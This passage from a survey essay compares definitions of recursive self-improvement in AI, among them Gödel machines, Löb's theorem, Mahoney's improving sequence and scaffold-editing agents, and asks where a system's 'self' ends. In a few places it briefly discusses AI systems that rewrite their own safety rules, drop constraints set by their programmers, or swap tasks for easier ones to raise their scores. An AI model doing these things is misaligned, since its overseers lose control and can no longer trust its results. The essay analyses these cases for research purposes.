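3. The change could count as part of R's method of solving it, so R was able to solve it all along.
4. This contradicts step 1, so R can't make any change that would let it solve the problem.

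Informally, he says, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the one it produces.

The argument fails because "can solve" changes its meaning. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to solve a puzzle, but could spend 10 hours devising a method that solves it in one. With a two-hour limit, the original program fails and the rewritten one succeeds. There is no contradiction, because step 1 was about what the old code could do in two hours.

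We could instead let "can solve" include anything R could ever solve through any number of rewrites. Step 3 is then correct, but the conclusion adds nothing because step 1 already assumes that no rewrite will ever help with this problem. R could also still become enormously better at every problem it can eventually solve. Good's and Chalmers's arguments need only that kind of improvement, such as designing in a day what used to take a thousand years.

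The proof would also rule out self-improving software, which Yampolskiy describes as common and well understood. None of the proof's steps involves recursion, so it applies equally to a spam filter that can't yet recognise a new type of junk mail, and implies that the filter could never learn to do so.

The filter's users keep giving it new examples, but a program with no outside input is more restricted. Here Yampolskiy cites a sounder result, that a program can't output another program of greater *algorithmic complexity*. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. If a parent program writes its successor without outside input, the parent's code is already a program that produces the successor, so the successor can be at most very slightly more complex. A mathematical definition by Matt Mahoney leads to a related limit.

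But software can become more capable while hardly becoming more complex in this sense. A short program can work out perfect play for every chess position with up to five pieces and store the answers in a huge table. The table has hardly any more algorithmic complexity than the program, because the program is enough to generate it. Yet a player with the table can look up a perfect move immediately, while a player with only the program must wait for it to finish.

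Some of Yampolskiy's other obstacles are more convincing. Bugs that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they could build up over many generations until the software fails or misjudges its successors. This is a practical problem that doesn't depend on a logical paradox. He also suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and that the problem could get worse as the system grows. That would stop a system that has to understand all of itself before changing anything, but it is less of a threat to one like Yudkowsky's seed AI, which begins with small parts.

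### Sorting by the part that changes

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) use "levels" differently in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. They sort self-improvement by the part of the system that changes. (This is Alexey Turchin, not the Valentin Turchin of the supercompiler.) An AI might improve its hardware, what it has learned, its code or its goal system, and each of these has several sublevels, about thirty in total. It could also run more copies of itself or acquire money and other resources.

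The paper guesses how many times more powerful some of these changes could make an AI:

| Change | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Optimising and debugging its code | 2 times |
| Writing new subprograms | 10 times |
| Rewriting its core | 100 times |
| Using specialised chips | 100 times |
| Running more AIs | 1,000 times |
| Getting more hardware | 1,000 to millions of times |

Getting more hardware has one of the largest figures in the table, although Yampolskiy excludes it from recursive improvement. The figures for rewriting code, which people usually picture when they think of self-improving AI, are among the smallest.

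The two schemes can describe the same change. If an AI edits its code, Turchin's scheme classifies the edit by what changed, the code, while Yampolskiy's classifies it by whether it helped and whether it made later edits better. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that the ability to improve oneself can increase, which they call "meta-improvement", but they treat this as one special case of recursion. For them, recursion requires only a series of self-improvements in which earlier results help to produce later ones. Even the compiler's 3% gain might qualify by that standard, since it depended on opportunities that the first pass had exposed.

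They also separate *evolutionary* changes, such as learning, adding computers and upgrading modules, from *revolutionary* ones, which alter the AI's architecture, goals or main algorithm. Revolutionary changes bring most of the gains but are riskier for the AI itself. A program that overwrites the instructions it is running may crash, so the paper predicts that an AI would edit a copy instead. It would then have to test the copy, check that it shares the AI's goals, and decide which of the two to switch off. The paper overstates the problem when it calls rewriting one's own running code impossible, because self-modifying code of the kind on Yampolskiy's bottom level does exactly that. Still, the risk of crashing is a good reason for an AI to work on a copy.

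Testing the copy could take a long time. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% advantage takes more than 10,000 games, with 5,050 wins to 4,950 as an example result. Even that isn't very convincing, because if there are no draws, two equally good programs would produce a score at least that lopsided in favour of the new one about one time in six. Forty thousand games would give much firmer evidence of the same advantage. As the improvements get smaller, an AI would therefore have to spend more and more of its time checking that they are real.

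Turchin and Denkenberger claim that an AI could become superintelligent without any recursion. If each of the thirty sublevels can only double the AI's power before its gains run out, and the gains multiply, the total increase is 2^30, or just over a billion times. For one AI that starts at human level, they equate this with a billion people and call it a mild superintelligence. Multiplying their larger guesses gives about 10^33, which they say is not a meaningful prediction.

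The figure of a billion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the gains multiply. The evidence for this comes from computer chess, where the benefits of adding processors and making each one faster multiplied when combined. It covers only two kinds of hardware improvement in one game, before either had reached its limit. Many of the thirty sublevels probably overlap, since an AI that has already made its code efficient may gain less from specialised chips, and more copies are of little use without more hardware to run them. If only ten of the doublings are independent, the total gain is about a thousandfold.

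## Mathematical definitions: Gödel machines, improving sequences and bounded recursion

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that would prove a change to itself worthwhile before making it. By contrast, an AI that tests its changes by playing chess may need tens of thousands of games to confirm a small gain. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

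A Gödel machine starts with two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for changes to make. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

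u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

In words, running the rewrite at time t₁ gives a higher expected utility, u, than keeping the present code. If the machine proves this before t₁, it runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard.

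"Carrying on" includes searching for other rewrites. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward per step and has a million steps left. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and then earns 2 units per step would bring in 1,998,000 units, compared with 1,000,000 for never changing. But suppose the machine can also show that its proof searcher will find another rewrite after 100,000 steps, which installs instantly and earns 3 units per step. Waiting for that one earns 2,800,000 units, so the machine should reject the first rewrite if it would delete the proof searcher. If the first rewrite would leave the searcher running, the machine should accept it, because it can then have both rewrites and earn 2,897,000 units.

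### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes in this way is worth more than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem is itself the claim that rewriting now is better than waiting. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it.

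The guarantee needs axioms that are true, at least about whatever the proof relies on. Consistency isn't enough, because axioms that don't contradict one another can still be wrong. For example, if a robot's axioms put its battery life at ten hours when it is really two, the robot could correctly derive that a long trip is worthwhile and end up stranded.

Schmidhuber calls these rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine can't prove any target theorem, and that even with unlimited computing power it must ignore improvements it can't prove useful.

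The search can also be very slow, because the initial searcher runs many proof-finding programs in turn and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If each extra bit of length halves the share, a proof-finding program 100 bits long gets about one step in 10^30. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but it has to find the first proof with the initial searcher.

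Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This isn't convincing, since engineers seldom prove that a change will help. They try it and measure the result. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the original assumption impractical, and the agent it describes relies on tests instead of proofs.

A Gödel machine that rewrites itself is self-improving, as measured by expected utility. Its self-improvement can also be recursive, because the machine can rewrite its searcher and because the proof must account for a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. But the definition doesn't require recursion, since the machine might change only its problem solver. If the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action forever, it may delete its searcher to save time, which ends its self-improvement. The theorem doesn't cover the size of the gains,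 so it doesn't predict an intelligence explosion.

Schmidhuber also offers a version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine makes a change once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. This may help with what Yampolskiy calls the procrastination paradox, in which a system puts off a good change forever because making it later always looks just as good. However, the machine may then modify itself without improving.

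### Trusting a successor's proofs

The machine also has to reason about what its rewritten self will prove. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. For any statement P, if a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Consistent axioms therefore can't establish in general that whatever they prove is true. If they could, they would establish this for "0 = 1" as well, and would then prove that 0 = 1.

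Suppose a machine is deciding whether to build a successor that will take any action it can prove safe. The machine can't examine all those actions in advance, especially if the successor is more intelligent, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee if both use the same axioms. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

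A Gödel machine doesn't need a general guarantee for every rewrite. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine still working through a long set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever brings reward. A short proof could show that it should stop and press the lever, and the proof doesn't depend on anything the machine will prove later.

The obstacle matters more when the searcher keeps running after the rewrite. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the searcher outweighs the small drawback. But if the searcher would ever approve a harmful rewrite, speeding it up would make that happen sooner. To rule that out, the machine has to show that whatever it proves later will be true. A machine with a finite life could, in principle, check one by one the conclusions of every proof its successor will have time to find, but this would take far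 longer than letting the successor run.

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove in advance about reasoning as strong as its own. It doesn't show that successors will go wrong or that self-improvement is impossible. A system that accepts changes because they score well on a test avoids this limit, but it has no proof that the next change will be safe.

### Mahoney's improving sequence

In June 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked the members of a mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement. As Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, explained, he wanted a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded genetic algorithms, where a fitness function the agents didn't choose selects among random changes, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. That September he posted a draft paper with a definition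 of his own, which Yampolskiy restates. It runs roughly as follows:

- A *goal* G gives a score to every number that a program might output.
- P(t) is the number that program P outputs when its input is t and it has t steps to run. If P doesn't finish in time, P(t) is 0.
- P *has the goal* G if extra time never lowers its score and there is always some longer time that raises it.
- Q *improves on* P if both have the goal, Q scores higher at some time limit, and P doesn't then overtake it at longer ones.
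- An *improving sequence* is an infinite series of programs in which each improves on the one before.
- P₁ is *recursively self-improving* if each program in such a sequence, starting with P₁, outputs the next when its input is −1.

A simple program meets this definition. Its goal is to output large numbers, and its score is the number it outputs. Program Pₙ stores the constant n. It outputs t + n when given a time t, and prints a copy of itself with n raised by one when given −1. P₅ scores 105 on an input of 100, and P₆ scores 106. Every program in the sequence has the goal, because a larger t gives a larger output. Each also improves on the previous one, because it scores one point more whenever both have time to finish. The sequence never ends, so P₁ is recursively self-improving by Mahoney's definition.

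Yet the method of improvement is always to add one. The thousandth program is no better at improving than the first, so the sequence improves itself through successors but isn't recursive in the sense of "getting better at getting better". It isn't explosive either, although the scores eventually pass any level. If we scored each output x as 2^x, the same programs would double their score in every generation, so the rate of growth depends on the scale, a problem Chalmers also faced.

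Mahoney called the program he posted with the draft "rather trivial". In an exchange soon afterwards, reproduced in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Denis argued that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal. In the counting example, one program could produce the same scores without printing new copies, by keeping n in memory and repeatedly adding one to it.

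He then suggested that the real distinction was whether the process uses information that wasn't available at the start. The agents must know the goal and be able to test their own progress towards it. On this basis he counted books on how to write books, and genetic engineering of humans for larger brains, but not machine learning, evolution or economic development. The examples don't fit the rule very well, since geneticists could hardly find out which genes to change without experiments. The rule also doesn't exclude the counting program, which uses no outside information.

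*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) starts from the condition that new software should be better at creating future software, which Mahoney's definition doesn't require. The counting program fails this condition. Wang proved that computable systems of a restricted type can meet his definition. In simulations, the time they took to find the best program grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number would only double the search time. Of the four labels, recursive self-improvement fits this definition. The definition doesn't imply an explosion, because a search for the best program in a fixed set can't improve further once it finds that program.

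### Log n bits

Mahoney also proved a limit on the algorithmic complexity of the programs in his sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce each one. To recreate Pₙ, we need P₁, the number n, and a short instruction to run P₁ on −1, run the result on −1, and so on until we reach the nth program. Only n changes from one generation to the next, and writing it in binary takes about log₂ n bits. If K stands for complexity, then:

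K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms

After a million generations, the program can have gained only about 20 bits, and after a billion, about 30.

The gain can at least be greater than zero. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes Peter de Blanc's reply to a member of the mailing list who assumed that no machine can output a more complex one. De Blanc described a machine that outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. There are infinitely many model numbers but only finitely many machines up to any given complexity, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine. The machine copies itself in the same way as the counting program and adds only a longer model number, so a gain in complexity needn't be useful.

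A useful gain needn't add complexity either, as with the table of perfect chess endgames. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games by playing against itself. If a fixed rule supplies the random numbers used in training, the trained player is hardly more complex than the short program that trained it, however long the training took.

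The bound does matter for facts about the outside world. If someone flips a coin 1,000 times and hides the results, a program with no outside input can't work them out by improving itself, even over a billion generations. Yampolskiy concludes from Mahoney's result that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. That seems right for such facts, but much too strong for skills that a program can develop by computing for longer. The bound stops applying once a program takes in new data, because P₁ and n are then no longer enough to recreate its successors.

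*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies related limits to language models. It argues that they must build and test explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models to improve themselves, and allows that a neural network could do this. Writing an equation, like generating text, can't add information to a closed system, but it may make the information already there much easier to use. Testing the equation against an experiment can add information.

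### Experience in place of proof

Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* relies on experience instead of proof. It lets a learner modify itself, including the way it makes modifications. The learner periodically checks whether reward has been arriving faster since each surviving change, and undoes the changes that fail this check. The algorithm can still keep a change that only happened to come before a lucky period.

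Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues gave experience a larger role in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). They designed a system that starts from a small hand-written seed and builds models of its environment and of itself as it works. Their prototype learned to hold a spoken conversation, with gestures, by watching people converse. Nivel and Thórisson had argued that a self-programming system must proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

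Yampolskiy describes the formal idea in "Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement" as an *autocatalytic set*, a collection in which each member can be produced by other members. For example, one model might predict that a listener will look at an object when the speaker points to it. The system could use that prediction to explain what happened next and form a further model, which might in turn help it revise the first. "Bounded" means that the designers exclude some elements from self-modification.

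The prototype clearly counts as self-improving, since it changed its own models and became able to do a task it couldn't do before. It is less clear whether the improvement was recursive. The design allows earlier models to help build later ones. But if the procedure for building models stayed the same, the process was closer to what Yudkowsky calls non-recursive optimization, in which one part of a system improves another. Settling the question would take evidence that the system learned its next task faster because it had changed how it learns, not just that it learned to converse.

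### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that lasting self-improvement requires a system to contain an adequate description of itself. They compare this requirement to von Neumann's threshold, below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves.

Zhang and colleagues start from a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable rule that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. It follows that a program can recover its own code without being given it. The simplest example is a *quine*, a program that prints its own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that recovers its code, simulates itself for up to T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified successor. They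 conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture.

The central equation of the construction is:

φ_ω ≃ φ_{M∘V∘f_T(ω)}

Here f_T is the simulator, V the evaluator, M the modifier, ω the program's code and φ the function a program computes. Taken literally, the equation means that the program and its modified version give the same output for every input. The paper's measure of performance depends only on the function computed, so the first modification doesn't improve performance. Applying Kleene's theorem to a rule for *printing* the modified code easily fixes this. But the repaired theorem still only gives the program access to its own code, and doesn't make the next version any better.

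The paper also proves that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. In the proof, an evaluator accepts every change, and the program counts through all possible strings until it reaches the target program, then installs it. This brute-force search would take far too long in practice. The successor could be brilliant or do nothing, so the result is about self-modification and doesn't show that the program would improve. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a program could rewrite any safety rule in its own code, so people must enforce a firm rule from outside. It doesn't follow that the program would choose to rewrite the rule, but Nivel's designers would have reason to keep their boundaries where Nivel can't change them.

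A second theorem is meant to show that the architecture is necessary. It assumes that the system gets none of its code from outside and can compute and make any edit to any part of itself. Both assumptions are much stronger than improvement requires. A coding agent that opens its own source file may be getting its code from outside, but it can still use what it reads to write a better version. A system that could never edit one small module might improve everything else for years. Zhang and colleagues say that a system with outside access to its code isn't fully autonomous. That may be a reasonable use of "autonomous", but it doesn't imply that the system would stop improving.

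The proof also assumes that a system must output its whole code to change part of it, but a program can overwrite one number in its memory without outputting the rest of its code.

The architecture is also not enough to produce lasting gains. The counting program is already almost a quine. With an added step in which it briefly simulates itself and approves whatever it finds, it would have every part that Zhang and colleagues require, but it would still only add one. They acknowledge that their conjecture doesn't guarantee better performance, which depends on the evaluator and the modifier. They also leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. To connect the threshold to recursive self-improvement, they would need to show that a more accurate self-description leads to larger later gains, but none of their theorems measures gains.

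## The definitions compared, and what counts as the self

Zhang and colleagues require a system to describe itself, which it can hardly do until someone has settled what "itself" includes. The six main definitions disagree on this and on most other points. In the table below, Good's row describes the explosion he predicted, Yudkowsky's describes a strongly self-improving process, Yampolskiy's describes his top level, and Schmidhuber's describes a single rewrite by a Gödel machine.

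| | Must the system change its own code? | Must performance rise? | Must the improver get better? | Must growth continue or accelerate? | Does a successor count as the self? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Yes | Yes, but he leaves this unstated | Must continue far past the human level | Yes, in effect |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it may stall | Unclear |
| Chalmers | No | Yes | Yes, at least in proportion | Must continue for as many generations as the argument needs | Yes |
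| Yampolskiy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must continue, with growing gains | Yes, if it has the same goals |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes, in expectation and with a proof | No | No | Only as a rewrite of the same machine |
| Mahoney | No | Yes | No | Must continue forever, at any pace | Yes |

The six definitions agree only that performance must rise. The two mathematical definitions are the most exact, but they are the only ones that don't require a better improver, which is the condition most people have in mind when they call a process recursive. Good's row resembles Chalmers' because Chalmers was making Good's argument precise.

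### Five cases

A virus that rewrites its code to avoid detection fails all six definitions, although it may change more of its own code than any other system discussed here. This result depends on how we measure performance. Suppose antivirus scanners learn to recognise each version of the virus after a week. This week's version gets past this week's scanner and last week's doesn't, so the virus's author could call the new version an improvement. But the two versions do equally well against a scanner that has seen neither. Mahoney's definition uses one fixed scoring rule for the whole sequence of versions, so the new version would not count as an improvement just because the scanners had changed.

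A genetic algorithm that tunes a route planner finds better settings, but its rules for mutation and selection stay the same. Yudkowsky would call this weak self-improvement, and Yampolskiy puts it on his middle level. Chalmers considers whether evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but sets it aside because he means something more direct by "creation".

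Mahoney informally requires agents to choose their own fitness function. His formal definition omits this requirement but still excludes this planner, because the planner's scores can't rise forever. If it has ten settings with a hundred possible values each, there are 10^20 combinations, and at least one of them is best. A genetic algorithm that evolved programs of unlimited length might satisfy the formal definition but break the informal requirement.

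The definitions start to give different results when an AI designs a different and better AI. Suppose it never edits itself, and each AI in the series designs the next with equally large gains. This would meet Good's, Chalmers's and Mahoney's definitions. A Gödel machine could also build a second machine if that earned it reward, but this would be ordinary work for its problem solver, not one of the rewrites that Schmidhuber's theorem covers. Yudkowsky's definition is harder to apply. The designer's own code hasn't changed, so strictly speaking it hasn't improved itself. But if the new AI takes over the design work, the feedback matches his description.

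Agents that edit only their scaffold already exist. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model several times for a better version, and returns the version that scores highest. They then gave this improver its own code to improve. They don't call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

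Whether a language model that changes its own scaffold is doing weak or strong self-improvement, in Yudkowsky's terms, depends on what counts as the improver. If the improver is the model alone, a constant intelligence works on a growing body of code, which is weak self-improvement. If it is the model and scaffold together, better scaffold code helps with the next round of changes, which is strong self-improvement. Chen and colleagues favour the wider reading when they say that a model becomes an agent only inside a loop with tools and memory. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is instead whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A change to the scaffold can do that while the model stays the same, though the survey notes that such systems may still use a fixed procedure to propose and judge their changes.

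*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the model's frozen weights and C is the code and scaffolding that can change. It warns that frozen weights are not enough evidence that the system's abilities will level off. For example, an agent might write an equation solver, keep it as a tool, and then solve equations that the model alone gets wrong. The paper points out that agents in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can by default write and run code during a task.

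The frozen weights contain most of what the agent knows, so an agent that can't change them can't change much of what makes it good at improving things. An ordinary self-modifying program also leaves the computer's processor unchanged, but this is a much smaller omission because the processor contains no knowledge of programming.

The last case is a company whose staff and current model build the next model together. Good expected people and machines to work closely together before the first ultraintelligent machine, so he would place this case before the explosion. Yudkowsky would put it in one of his programmer-dominated epochs. Yampolskiy would call the improvement indirect, and hesitates to call it self-improvement while the staff stay the same. Mahoney listed computer-aided design of faster computers among his examples of self-improvement, so he might accept this case too.

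Chalmers might accept it, because he stipulates that people with brain implants and "technologically extended minds" count as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be an AI+. A researcher who does much of her thinking with an AI model might qualify. But he was writing about enhanced individuals, and treating a company with thousands of employees as one extended mind is a stretch.

Mixed authorship also occurs outside companies. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* sorts changes by whether the agent makes them, a separate "teacher" does, or both contribute. It classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine as a joint case because a diagnosis and an evaluation also shape the agent's edits to itself.

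### The program as the self

The virus and the genetic algorithm fail wherever we draw the boundary of the self, but the results in the other three cases depend a good deal on where we draw it.

The narrowest definition of the self is a single program with its stored data. Its advantage is that we can check for changes by comparing the files before and after. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber builds a description of the initial code into the machine's axioms, so it is clear from the start which changes are changes to the machine. An engineer can also use this boundary to decide which files to lock.

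Yudkowsky gives a deeper reason for treating a program differently from its successor. He asks when an AI could properly use the word "I", and suggests that part of the answer lies in planning. The first step of a three-step plan is useless unless the AI goes on to do the other two. An AI editing itself could begin a long series of changes that is useful only when complete, because it can decide to carry out the later steps. If it hands the work to a successor, it can only predict that the successor will finish.

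This difference is one of degree, because an edit can also change an AI's goals. Editing and replacing are also hard to separate in practice. One AI might overwrite its own file with an improved version, while another saves the same version under a new name, starts it and shuts itself down. The same program ends up running in both cases, so it would be odd to say that only the first AI improved itself.

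Yampolskiy points out that this problem gets worse as improvement continues, because a recursive system may replace most of its code from one generation to the next. If a 1,000-line program replaces a random half of its lines each generation, only about one original line is left after ten generations. He asks what "self" then refers to, and suggests avoiding the question by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". On this reading, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than trying to improve itself.

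The new name works well for the programs of 2015, but less well for language models, whose abilities are mostly in weights that nobody wrote as source code. A company could train a much better model by running nearly the same training code on more data, which would hardly improve the source code. An agent that rewrites its scaffold does improve source code, so the name, read literally, fits the agent better than the company, even though the company's new model may be a far bigger advance.

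Under Yampolskiy's suggestion, only the goals have to last. This is a reasonable way to identify a series of systems, but he suspects that improving systems may drop constraints their programmers gave them. If a system also dropped its original goal, the series would end under this definition, even if every later system was more capable than the last.

### The lineage as the self

Good and Chalmers don't need to settle what counts as the self. They ask whether machines will become far more intelligent than people, and the answer is the same whether each machine rewrites itself or builds a new one. A lineage of machines also fits how companies develop AI, since they release a series of models rather than leave one model to rewrite itself.

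*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a definition of this kind. A system produces "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build is better at the next round of improvement, either getting a similar advance for less effort or a bigger advance from the same resources and information. The process counts as recursive self-improvement if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to build the next. Suppose one model needs 1,000 hours of computing to find a training method that saves 10%, and its successor needs only 800 hours to find another that saves as much. That is a recursive gain even if the two models share no code.

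The word "helps" makes this definition easy to apply to real models, but it leaves open how much help is enough. If a model wrote 5% of the code used to train the next one, and people wrote the rest, the two do not obviously belong to one lineage in the sense Good and Chalmers had in mind. Chalmers's stricter definition requires each system to *create* the next, but few present-day models have a single creator. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* allows versions to form a chain, a tree in which each has one parent, or a graph. A company's models probably look most like a graph, since a new model may get its training data from one earlier model and much of its code from another.

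### The organisation as the self

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the whole system of AI research and development as the self. This system includes the models doing the research and everything needed to evaluate, train and release their successors, and it may include the researchers. Burtsev's reason is that an improvement in one model matters to the next only if it gets through all these stages. If a model proposes ten times as many experiments as before, but the company has only enough chips to run the original number, most of the gain is lost.

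Burtsev uses "operational closure" to mean the fraction of the gain that gets through. It doesn't measure how few people are involved. A company with many human reviewers can score highly if they check and use the AI's work efficiently, while a fully automated process can score badly if most of its output fails the tests. Drawing the boundary around the model alone would leave out these differences.

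Even a whole organisation may be too narrow to count as the self. Suppose that each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there, after allowing for research getting harder. If the laboratory works alone, its successive gains shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 and eventually die away. Now suppose there are two such laboratories, and each unit at one also leads to 0.5 units at the other, which reads its papers and hires its staff. One unit at the first laboratory now produces 0.7 there and 0.5 at the second, or 1.2 in all. The next round produces 1.44, and each later round produces more. Burtsev proves, for a simplified model in which improvements spread without delay, that a group of laboratories can amplify its own improvements even when none of its members could do so alone.

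This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how two people could agree on every fact about an industry and still disagree about whether anything in it was self-amplifying, because one was talking about a laboratory and the other about the pair. AI systems may have no natural boundary between individual and group. Yudkowsky suggested that the sharp distinction between the two may be peculiar to human minds, because AIs might share thoughts and memories directly.

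### Does all technology improve itself?

Once the self includes people, chips and rival laboratories, it is hard to justify leaving out the things they depend on. Laboratories need chip factories, which need toolmakers, power stations and universities. If we include all of these, the self is more or less the whole economy, and people were using its products to make better products long before computers existed. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions writing, printing and digital networks as ways to preserve and share what earlier workers learned. Each made later inventions easier. If this counts as self-improvement, the term applies to printing houses as well as AI companies.

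Mahoney tried to exclude such cases by considering goals as well as outside information. In his examples of what doesn't count, the parts and the whole have different goals. A teacher's goals differ from a student's, and people work to earn money, not to build a complex economy. This criterion would exclude the printing house, but it would probably also exclude the AI company, since its engineers work for money too. It also fits badly with his own list, which accepts computer-aided design of faster computers but rejects economic development, although the first is part of the second.

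The objection is correct that a wide boundary leaves the "self" in self-improvement with almost no meaning. But a technology must still meet the criteria in the table's other columns to count as *recursively* self-improving. *From Grind to Grasp* cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up under these conditions if enough people join in and share their results. But if each advance takes more work than the last, faster progress isn't clear evidence that the improver is getting better.

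The best reply is to fix the boundary before running the test. Suppose a company with 100 researchers takes 12 months to build its second model. It then hires 50 more and takes 9 months to build its third, a comparable advance. If the boundary includes the whole company and its hiring, the company has become faster at improving its models. If it includes only the models and the original staff, the new researchers are an outside input, and building a model took 1,350 person-months instead of 1,200. Someone who chose the boundary after seeing these figures could report either result. Even the increase in person-months wouldn't prove that the AI didn't help, because the third model may have been harder to build.

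The boundary must also specify whether the tests are part of the self. Liu and colleagues place the model and the scaffold inside the agent and its tasks outside, in the environment, but they also list the environment among the things an improver may change. An agent that can swap its tasks for easier ones will score higher without changing itself.

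## Improving the improver: what separates recursive from ordinary self-improvement

Wherever we draw the boundary of the self, most authors agree on which part inside it has to change before self-improvement counts as recursive. It is the improver. They agree less about what has to happen to it. "Improving the improver" can mean three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. An *edited improver*: the system changes its own improver, for better or worse.
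2. A *better improver*: the changed improver produces better improvements than the old one did.
3. A *reinvested improver*: the system uses the better improver to improve the improver again.

It is easy to edit an improver without making it better. Lenat's program Eurisko could rewrite its own control loop, the code that chose what to work on next. Lenat had hoped it would make useful changes, but he reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the attempts "always resulted in bugs".

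An improver can also get better without using the gain to improve itself further. Suppose we give the postcode program a second routine that only chooses the step size for the tuning routine. The second routine picks 0.01. With these smaller steps, the tuning routine finds an ink setting that bigger steps miss, so it is now a better improver. But it adjusts only the ink setting, so its improvement doesn't help the program choose the next step size.

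Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler reinvests its gains, using its extra speed to look for more ways to speed itself up. The gains still level off, so even an improver that reinvests them may fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

### How recent papers put it

Under some papers' definitions, the improver itself does not have to change. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any iterative process in which a system improves its own future performance, which would include a spam filter. Its preferred term is the narrower "recursive self-design", for cases where an AI-driven process modifies an AI system and the versions it keeps can serve as starting points for later rounds. A language model that rewrites a customer-service bot's instructions every week, starting each time from last week's version, could meet that condition even though the model itself never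 changes.

Most of the other definitions from 2026 require at least an edited improver. Chengshuai Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, writes one round of improvement as

A′ = I(A, D, B)

Here A is the agent, D is its recorded experience, B is its budget, and I is an "improvement operator" that turns the agent into a new version, A′. The process is recursive if the changes the system accepts alter I, or the range of changes it can effectively search, so that the system will propose different changes in future. An agent that keeps rereading its work with a fixed prompt doesn't qualify.

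However, different changes are not necessarily better. Yang's system accepts a change only if the agent does better on held-out tasks and passes its safety checks, but those tasks measure what the agent can do, not how good it is at finding changes. The condition about the search range is also easy to meet. For example, a coding agent that learns to query databases can then propose changes to itself that use a database, so it might count as recursive even though its procedure for proposing changes is the same.

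*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* asks whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next one, which likewise leaves open whether the alteration helps. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use "recursive development" to describe a system modifying the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future updates. They study how unsafe behaviour passes from one version of a system to the next, so it makes sense for them to look for any edit to the improver, and they would especially want to catch one that makes it worse.

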